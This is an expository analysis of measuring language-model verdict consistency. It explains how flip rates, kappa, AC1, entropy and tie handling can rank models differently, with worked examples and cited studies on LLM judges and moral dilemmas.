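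| Share of "it depends" | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that set "wrong" against "not wrong" | 50% | 32% | 12.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Flip rate, ties dropped | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined |
| Flip rate, ties as a third verdict | 50% | 64% | 62.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Flip rate, ties as "not wrong" or as half a disagreement | 50% | 48% | 37.5% | 18% | 0% |

Outright contradictions become rarer as ties increase. But if ties count as a third verdict, the flip rate rises at first, because the model has three answers to alternate between. It doesn't fall below 50% until more than two thirds of the replies are ties. Under the half-point rule, the flip rate falls as soon as ties appear. If ties are dropped, the rate stays the same however many there are.

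Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, observed both effects in a non-moral task. Four models compared pairs of news summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries, for a total of eight settings. Adding an "equal" option reduced direct reversals in seven settings but increased total disagreement in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Direct reversals fell to 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% the model declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

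Offering a tie option can also change a model's answers even if the model almost never chooses it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The extra option apparently made it favour the first summary more strongly.

The results were different when the models judged each quality, such as fluency, separately and wrote an analysis before choosing. Combining that analysis with the "equal" option reduced total disagreement by 44–65%. But the models declared a tie in both orders on 51–67% of pairs and picked the same winner twice on only 9–29%, compared with 37–73% when they wrote the analysis without an "equal" option. Much of the improvement therefore came from declining to choose. A tie may be the right answer for two nearly identical summaries. Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting the share of consistent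 winners beside the disagreement rate so that readers can see whether lower disagreement came with fewer consistent winners.

For moral dilemmas, the best evidence comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. They tested their small model on the MoralChoice scenarios before training, after training, and with four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. A flip here means that reversing the order of the options changed the verdict.

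| Version of the model | Flips, ambiguous dilemmas | Ambiguity recognised, ambiguous dilemmas | Flips, clear dilemmas | Clear dilemmas called irresolvable, of 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.3% | 16.0% | 1.2% | 5 |
| After training | 6.6% | 19.1% | 0.7% | 3 |
| With targeted examples | 2.1% | 22.1% | 0.9% | 32 |
| With random examples | 4.3% | 30.3% | 4.4% | 103 |

After training, the flip rate on ambiguous dilemmas fell by 7.7 percentage points, while recognition of ambiguity rose by only 3.1. Extra ties can therefore explain less than half of the improvement, unless the model also stopped recognising ambiguity in many other cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues seem right that the training made the model more decisive without making it ignore moral conflict.

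With the random examples, however, recognition of ambiguity rose by 14.3 points and flips fell by 10, so extra ties could account for the entire gain. The model also called 103 clear dilemmas irresolvable, although nearly everyone would agree on their answers, and it flipped more often on the clear dilemmas than before. A researcher who looked only at the flip rate on ambiguous dilemmas would prefer this version to the trained one.

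A model can declare more ties and still flip more often. When the trained model judged human arguments, its declared ties rose from 3.6% to 8.8% of pairs, and its flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

Many models have rarely chosen ties even when allowed to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models, since superseded, which of two patients should receive a kidney. When they also offered a coin flip, people chose it much more often than any model did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but ties remained rare.

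Forcing a model to choose does not necessarily make its answers vary between runs, even on dilemmas that divide experts. Chandak and colleagues wrote their 50 clinical dilemmas so that there was no obvious third option and the decision was hard to postpone. In 24 of them, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of 25 physicians. Yet 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero over ten runs, and their entropy was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

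Training can make models declare more ties without matching them to the cases where people were undecided. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on the kidney decisions of 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. The models began to declare ties, but more than 60% of these were on cases where the person had made a choice. The models also failed to declare a tie in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

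## Why two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders

Model A, whose verdicts split 95/5 on every dilemma, is steadier than Model B according to some consistency scores and less steady according to others. Model B never changes its verdict on 80 dilemmas and tosses a coin on the other 20. These are their long-run scores:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.095 | 0.100 | A |
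| Reference flip rate | 0.050 | 0.100 | A |
| S | 0.81 | 0.80 | A |
| AC1 | 0.875 | 0.800 | A |
| Unanimous dilemmas, 3 runs | 86% | 85% | A |
| Unanimous dilemmas, 5 runs | 77% | 81% | B |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.286 | 0.200 | B |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 | B |

The scores differ in how heavily they penalise a rare deviation compared with an even split between answers, and in what they divide the penalty by. Sampling error plays no part in the reversal, because the figures are calculated from the models' true probabilities.

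### The penalty for a rare deviation

All of Model A's instability comes from 100 dilemmas on which its answers split 95/5, and all of Model B's comes from 20 on which its answers split 50/50. Before the averages are divided by anything else, Model A therefore has the better one whenever a 95/5 split adds less than a fifth as much to the score as a 50/50 split.

| Score | Penalty for 95/5 | Penalty for 50/50 | Ratio |
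|---|---|---|---|
| Reference flip rate | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.095 | 0.50 | 19% |
| Non-unanimity rate, 3 runs | 0.143 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Non-unanimity rate, 5 runs | 0.226 | 0.938 | 24% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.286 | 1 | 29% |
| Non-unanimity rate, 10 runs | 0.401 | 0.998 | 40% |

The two models almost tie on the pairwise flip rate because it is just under the 20% line. The non-unanimity rate crosses that line at four runs.

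No ratio is correct for every purpose. Someone who asks the same question twice is about equally likely to get contradictory answers from either model. But a clinic deciding which kinds of case it could leave to a model might reasonably prefer Model B, because that model's verdict never changes on 80 of the dilemmas and repeated runs would soon identify the other 20.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of language models as graders, shows this difference by reporting both the share of items on which the verdict varies and the average flip rate on those items. Their product is the pairwise flip rate. With ten runs, Model A's verdict would vary on about 40% of its dilemmas, with an average flip rate of 24% on those. Model B's would vary on 20%, with an average flip rate of 50%. The first number is the non-unanimity rate, which depends on the number of runs, so these figures are comparable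 only between models with the same number of runs.

Real data can also look different depending on how a score penalizes inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions and graded the replies of 13 models. GPT-3.5's majority result across the wordings differed from its result on the original question 16.5% of the time on a test of common misconceptions and 12.7% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems. But the share of questions with any disagreement between wordings was about 31% on both tests.

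### What the score divides by

Kappa and alpha divide by the spread of the model's own verdict mix. This spread can differ a great deal between models, so the division can change their order. S and normalised entropy divide by a fixed maximum, which is the same for every model that chooses from the same options, so the division cannot change the order within a study. Flip rates and raw entropy involve no such division.

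Researchers could apply the same division to any penalty. Model A's verdicts are 86% "wrong", so two drawn at random differ 24% of the time, 14% differ from the most common verdict, and the entropy is 0.58 bits. For Model B, whose verdicts are evenly split, the figures are 50%, 50% and 1 bit.

| Penalty | Model A, undivided | Model B, undivided | Model A, divided | Model B, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
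| Reference flip rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.286 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Subtracting the divided pairwise rates from one gives kappas of 0.61 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. After the division, Model B scores better whichever penalty we start with. Model A's lower kappa therefore comes from its lopsided mix, not from the way kappa treats rare deviations.

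The model with the lower flip rate will have the lower kappa if its verdict spread is smaller by a larger factor. Model B's flip rate is 1.05 times Model A's, but its spread is 2.1 times Model A's. Their kappas would be equal if Model B's flip rate rose to 0.197, about twice Model A's.

AC1 depends on the mix of verdicts in the opposite way to kappa. With two verdicts, one minus AC1 is the pairwise flip rate divided by one minus the spread, which gives 0.095/0.76 = 0.125 for Model A and 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 for Model B. Kappa and AC1 can therefore rank two models in opposite orders even if their flip rates are identical.

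Dividing by the spread can reverse a whole ranking. Of the three teams in Quarfoot and Levine's pilot example, those that disagreed about fewer pilots scored lower on both Fleiss' kappa and alpha.

Researchers have made opposite choices between these scores. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to give steady answers across prompts, uses pairwise agreement and omits Fleiss' kappa because of the kappa paradox. It also reports accuracy to catch models that give every item the same label, but accuracy can't be measured on hard moral dilemmas. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend that researchers who test language models as graders use a chance-corrected coefficient as the main score. Two teams following these different policies could rank Models A and B in opposite orders from the same verdict table.

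### When the scores must agree

On a single dilemma with two possible verdicts, flip rates and entropy cannot rank two models in opposite orders, because they all rise as the verdicts approach a 50/50 split. Models A and B swap ranks only because each score is an average over many dilemmas.

When a dilemma has more than two possible verdicts, flip rate and entropy can rank two models in opposite orders on that dilemma alone. Suppose one model's verdicts split 60/40, and another gives one verdict 73% of the time and three others 9% each. The 60/40 model has the higher pairwise flip rate (0.48 compared with 0.44) but the lower entropy (0.97 bits compared with 1.27). Its flip rate is higher because both of its verdicts are common, so two random samples often differ. The other model deviates from its main verdict less often, but its entropy is higher because those deviations are spread over three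 rare verdicts, each with a surprisal of about 3.5 bits.

*Majorisation* rules out such reversals. One model's verdicts majorise another's if, when each model's verdict shares are added up from largest to smallest, the first model's running total is at least as high at every step. The first model's verdicts are then more concentrated. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (2024) points out that several familiar diversity indices respect this order, including Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index (another name for the pairwise flip rate). The reference flip rate and the non-unanimity rate also respect it, although they can produce ties.

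In the example, the running totals are 0.60 and 1.00 for the 60/40 model and 0.73, 0.82, 0.91 and 1.00 for the 73% model. The 73% model is ahead at the first step and behind at the second, so neither majorises the other. Whenever this happens, at least two measures that respect majorisation will rank the models in opposite orders. Here, the share of verdicts outside the most common one is 0.40 for the 60/40 model and 0.27 for the 73% model, but the share outside the two most common is 0 for the 60/40 model and 0.18 for the 73% model.

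An 80/20 split majorises an 80/10/10 split. Both have a reference flip rate of 0.20, but entropy is 0.72 bits for the first and 0.92 bits for the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes entropy as capturing spread more fully than its reference flip rate, which is true in cases like this one.

Ecologists met the same problem when they compared the variety of species in different habitats. In 1973, Mark Hill placed the common diversity indices in one family, now known as Hill numbers. Applied to verdicts, a Hill number is the number of equally common verdicts that would be just as diverse. For order q, the formula is

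(p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)).

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that q sets the relative weight of rare and common items. At q = 0 every verdict that occurs counts equally, and as q grows, the result depends more on the most common verdict. At q = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. At q = 2 the result is one divided by the observed agreement. *On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex* (2026) identifies this result as the inverse Simpson index.

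| Order | Corresponding score | 60/40 | 73/9/9/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of different verdicts | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | Entropy | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 2 | Pairwise flip rate | 1.92 | 1.79 |
| Infinity | Reference flip rate | 1.67 | 1.37 |

Each column falls from top to bottom. Tom Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the curve of Hill numbers over all orders a diversity profile and shows that it never rises. The two profiles here cross between orders 1 and 2, so entropy (order 1) and the pairwise flip rate (order 2) rank the models differently. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) illustrates the cause with a species that has one individual among nine. That species adds 1 to the species count but only 1/81 to the sum of squared proportions used at order 2.

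Patil and Taillie (1982) described diversity as average rarity, so diversity indices differ only in how they measure each species' rarity. They also defined an intrinsic ordering, which ranks two communities only when the result does not depend on the measure chosen. For other pairs, which community is more diverse depends on how much weight one chooses to give rare species.

A similar test can compare two models over a whole set of dilemmas with two verdicts. Each model's dilemmas are sorted from steadiest to least steady, and the shares of the less common verdict are added up in that order. A model whose running total is never below the other's cannot score as more consistent on either flip rate, non-unanimity or entropy. Model A's total is higher for the first 88 dilemmas, where it reaches 4.4 against Model B's 4.0, but Model B's is higher from the 89th onwards and ends at 10 against 5.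 These scores can therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. The test does not cover kappa or AC1, which also depend on the verdict mix.

### A reversal caused by ties

Norman and colleagues reported results in which two models swapped order between exact match and kappa, though both scores measured agreement with people instead of self-consistency. They had 21 models choose the better of two chatbot answers in 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. On exact match, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked 6th, agreeing with the human verdict 84.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 ranked 14th, with 83.0%. On kappa, GPT-4.1 ranked 9th, with 0.451, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked 13th, with 0.440.

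The two scores cover different comparisons, so chance correction may not be what reverses the ranking. Exact match leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa evidently includes them. If kappa left them out too, Claude Sonnet 4's exact match of 0.843 and kappa of 0.440 would imply an expected agreement of (0.843 − 0.440)/(1 − 0.440) = 0.72. Norman and colleagues put expected agreement at about one third, which is what three equally common verdicts would give.

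The paper does not report how many ties there were, but we can estimate the number by assuming that Claude Sonnet 4 never declared a tie, and that both it and the human graders chose the two positions about equally often when they picked a winner. (Claude's measured preference for one position was only 0.8 percentage points.) A kappa of 0.440 would then mean that the human graders called a tie in about 22% of comparisons. The same assumptions predict a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.423, which matches the published value.

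Other combinations could produce these figures, but this one also fits the model's results on two collections where one answer is always better. On those collections, a model that always picks a side should have a kappa of about twice its exact match, minus one. Claude Sonnet 4 has an exact match of 0.817 on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. By this formula its kappa should be about 0.634, and the published kappa is 0.633.

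With 22% ties, GPT-4.1's kappa would have been about 0.42 if it had never declared a tie. Its published kappa of 0.451 suggests that it declared some ties and was often right. The two models therefore seem to switch order mainly because they handled ties differently. If both scores covered only the comparisons where people and both models picked a winner, Claude Sonnet 4 would almost certainly be ahead on both.

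Undecided answers may also explain a reversal at the top of JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match (0.964 to 0.956) but trails it on kappa (0.841 to 0.875). Gemini's kappa would be about 0.93 if it covered the same replies as exact match. It is lower, so kappa probably includes some replies, perhaps declared ties, that exact match leaves out.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report an average gap of 38.6 percentage points between exact match and kappa. They attribute it to the benchmark's balanced labels, which they say raise expected agreement. But expected agreement is lowest when all labels are equally common. If it were one third, an exact match of 0.843 on the same comparisons would give a kappa of 0.76, so chance correction would explain a gap of only 8 points.

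An appendix to the paper shows the effect of lopsided labels. In RewardBench, the third collection, the standard layout always puts the better answer in position A. Kappa is then zero for every model, so the gap between exact match and kappa is as large as exact match. After the researchers shuffled the positions, the gap averaged about 10 points. It was small because the models were usually right, which left few disagreements for kappa's correction for chance to magnify.

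### Steady answers that contradict one another

Some reversals arise because two scores measure different kinds of consistency. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), three small open models chose which of two people should get scarce help first. Three datasets concerned housing for homeless people, and a fourth concerned patients in an emergency department. The researchers combined many of these choices into a ranking of everyone in each dataset.

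They measured consistency within a run by counting circular choices, in which the model puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Cara, and Cara before Ann. Their coefficient is 1 if there are no circular choices and 0 if there are as many as possible. They compared rankings from different runs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it always gave the same circular answers, its verdicts would never flip, but they would not form a coherent order. If it picked a random order at the start of each run and stuck to it, its answers within each run would never be circular, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next.

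The real models showed a milder version of this contrast. Qwen2.5 7B had the most similar rankings between runs on all four datasets, but the most circular choices on three of them. Llama 3 8B had the fewest circular choices on all four, but its rankings were never the most similar between runs and were the least similar on two datasets. Pokharel and colleagues tabulate only the order of the models on each measure, so the differences may be small.

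Their tau also depends on more than whether choices repeat. Each run used a different random sample of 40% of the possible pairs, so two rankings could differ even if every choice was stable. More comparisons per person also make the combined ranking steadier. In their simulations, tau rose from about 0.55 with 20 people to 0.79 with 100, with the number of circular choices held at the same fraction of its maximum.

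Flip rates, kappa and entropy treat each pair of people as a separate dilemma, so they can't detect circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A researcher who wants a model to set priorities also needs a test for these.

Changing what the columns hold can also reverse a ranking. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their models repeatedly on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha over identical repeats (0.992), but it also changed its verdict most often when the two answers swapped places (18.9% of comparisons). It often favoured the first position, and did so consistently across repeats.

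### Two scores that gave the same order

Reversals are possible but not inevitable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both normalised entropy and three-run disagreement for their four models, and the order was the same:

| Model | Normalised entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 1.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 0.95 |
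| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 1.17 |

If the scores carried the same information, the ratio in the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of at most 1.32, which is too little to change the models' order, because neighbouring models differ by factors of 1.37 to 1.59 in how often their three runs disagreed. A much smaller variation could reverse the order of models A and B, whose pairwise flip rates differ by a factor of only 1.05.

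GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model on repeated runs, but when the researchers moved the instructions to a separate system message, its verdict changed on 39% of 100 unedited posts, compared with 11% for Claude, 19% for DeepSeek and 21% for Qwen. This reversal comes from the change to the prompt, since GPT-4.1 ranked first on both measures of repetition.

The sample may exaggerate GPT-4.1's sensitivity. The researchers chose the posts so that each of four verdicts made up a quarter of GPT-4.1's original answers. This over-represented its rarer verdicts, some of which probably differed from its usual answer by chance.

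### Separating reversals from noise

When a test is small, models can change rank even on a single score. Madur gave five models ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so on nine. With reasoning on, only Qwen3.5 matched on all ten, and the other four matched on nine. Every score was therefore 0.90 or 1.00, so a single pair decided each model's rank. Madur gives a margin of about ±0.20 and warns against treating these scores as precise rates.

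The average over all ten results is 0.94. If each of five models had exactly this rate and their results were independent, at least one would score 1.00 in 98% of such tests, overstating its true rate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards in general. Each model's score may be unbiased, but ranking the models selects for good luck, and a standard error for one model does not account for that.

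Researchers usually check a difference between two models by resampling the dilemmas. If the test has 100 dilemmas, they draw 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the runs for each dilemma drawn. They then recalculate both models' scores on that draw, record the difference, and repeat this several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the lead is probably not due to which dilemmas happened to be in the test.

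Using the same draw of dilemmas for both models matters because some dilemmas are hard for every model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) explains that separate confidence intervals discard this shared difficulty, which makes them unsuitable for comparing two models directly. Kappa also requires recalculating the verdict mix in every draw, because the mix depends on the dilemmas.

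To show that two scores rank a pair of models in opposite orders, a study has to find that each model leads on one of the scores by more than chance would explain. A comparison of Models A and B on pairwise flips and kappa would usually fail this test. With 100 dilemmas drawn at random from a larger pool and ten runs of each, the margin of error on the difference in flip rates would be about ±0.05, but the difference itself is only 0.005. Confirming Model A's lead on flips would take nearly 9,000 dilemmas. The difference in kappa, 0.19, would be about twice its standard error. Most studies would therefore find a tie on flips and a probable lead for Model B on kappa.

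Resampling cannot make up for having as few as ten pairs in a test. If a model matched on all ten, every resample will also contain ten matches, and the interval will have zero width. But a model that keeps its verdict on only 75% of such pairs would still score ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

Resampling should keep related dilemmas together, because they provide less evidence than independent ones. Madur's 21 most disputed scenarios included three versions of one case, so Madur also resampled the 19 underlying cases. Either way, the estimated effect of reasoning on agreement between models was about 0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.36. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of customer-support dialogues, simulated this problem before its experiment. The smallest difference in kappa it could reliably detect ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, depending on how strongly errors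 on the same dialogue were correlated.

Even very large tests cannot reliably rank many models with neighbouring scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions. When it resampled whole subject areas, five or six of the nine gaps between neighbours were almost always too small to confirm with that many questions. In the MT-Bench results of Norman and colleagues, ten of the 21 kappas lie between 0.430 and 0.451. The margin of error on each would be about ±0.03 if the comparisons were independent, so Claude Sonnet 4's 13th place is not very informative.

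Reporting a range of ranks is more honest than reporting a single rank. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build such ranges from tests between pairs of models. For example, if two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank is between third and seventh.

Moral tests often have too few cases to estimate a model's score precisely. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was the most stable of five models because its ranking of moral principles survived a change in presentation order in three of six sets of scenarios. DeepSeek's survived in one. If those four successes had been distributed at random among the two models' twelve results, GPT-5.2 would have had at least three of them 27% of the time.
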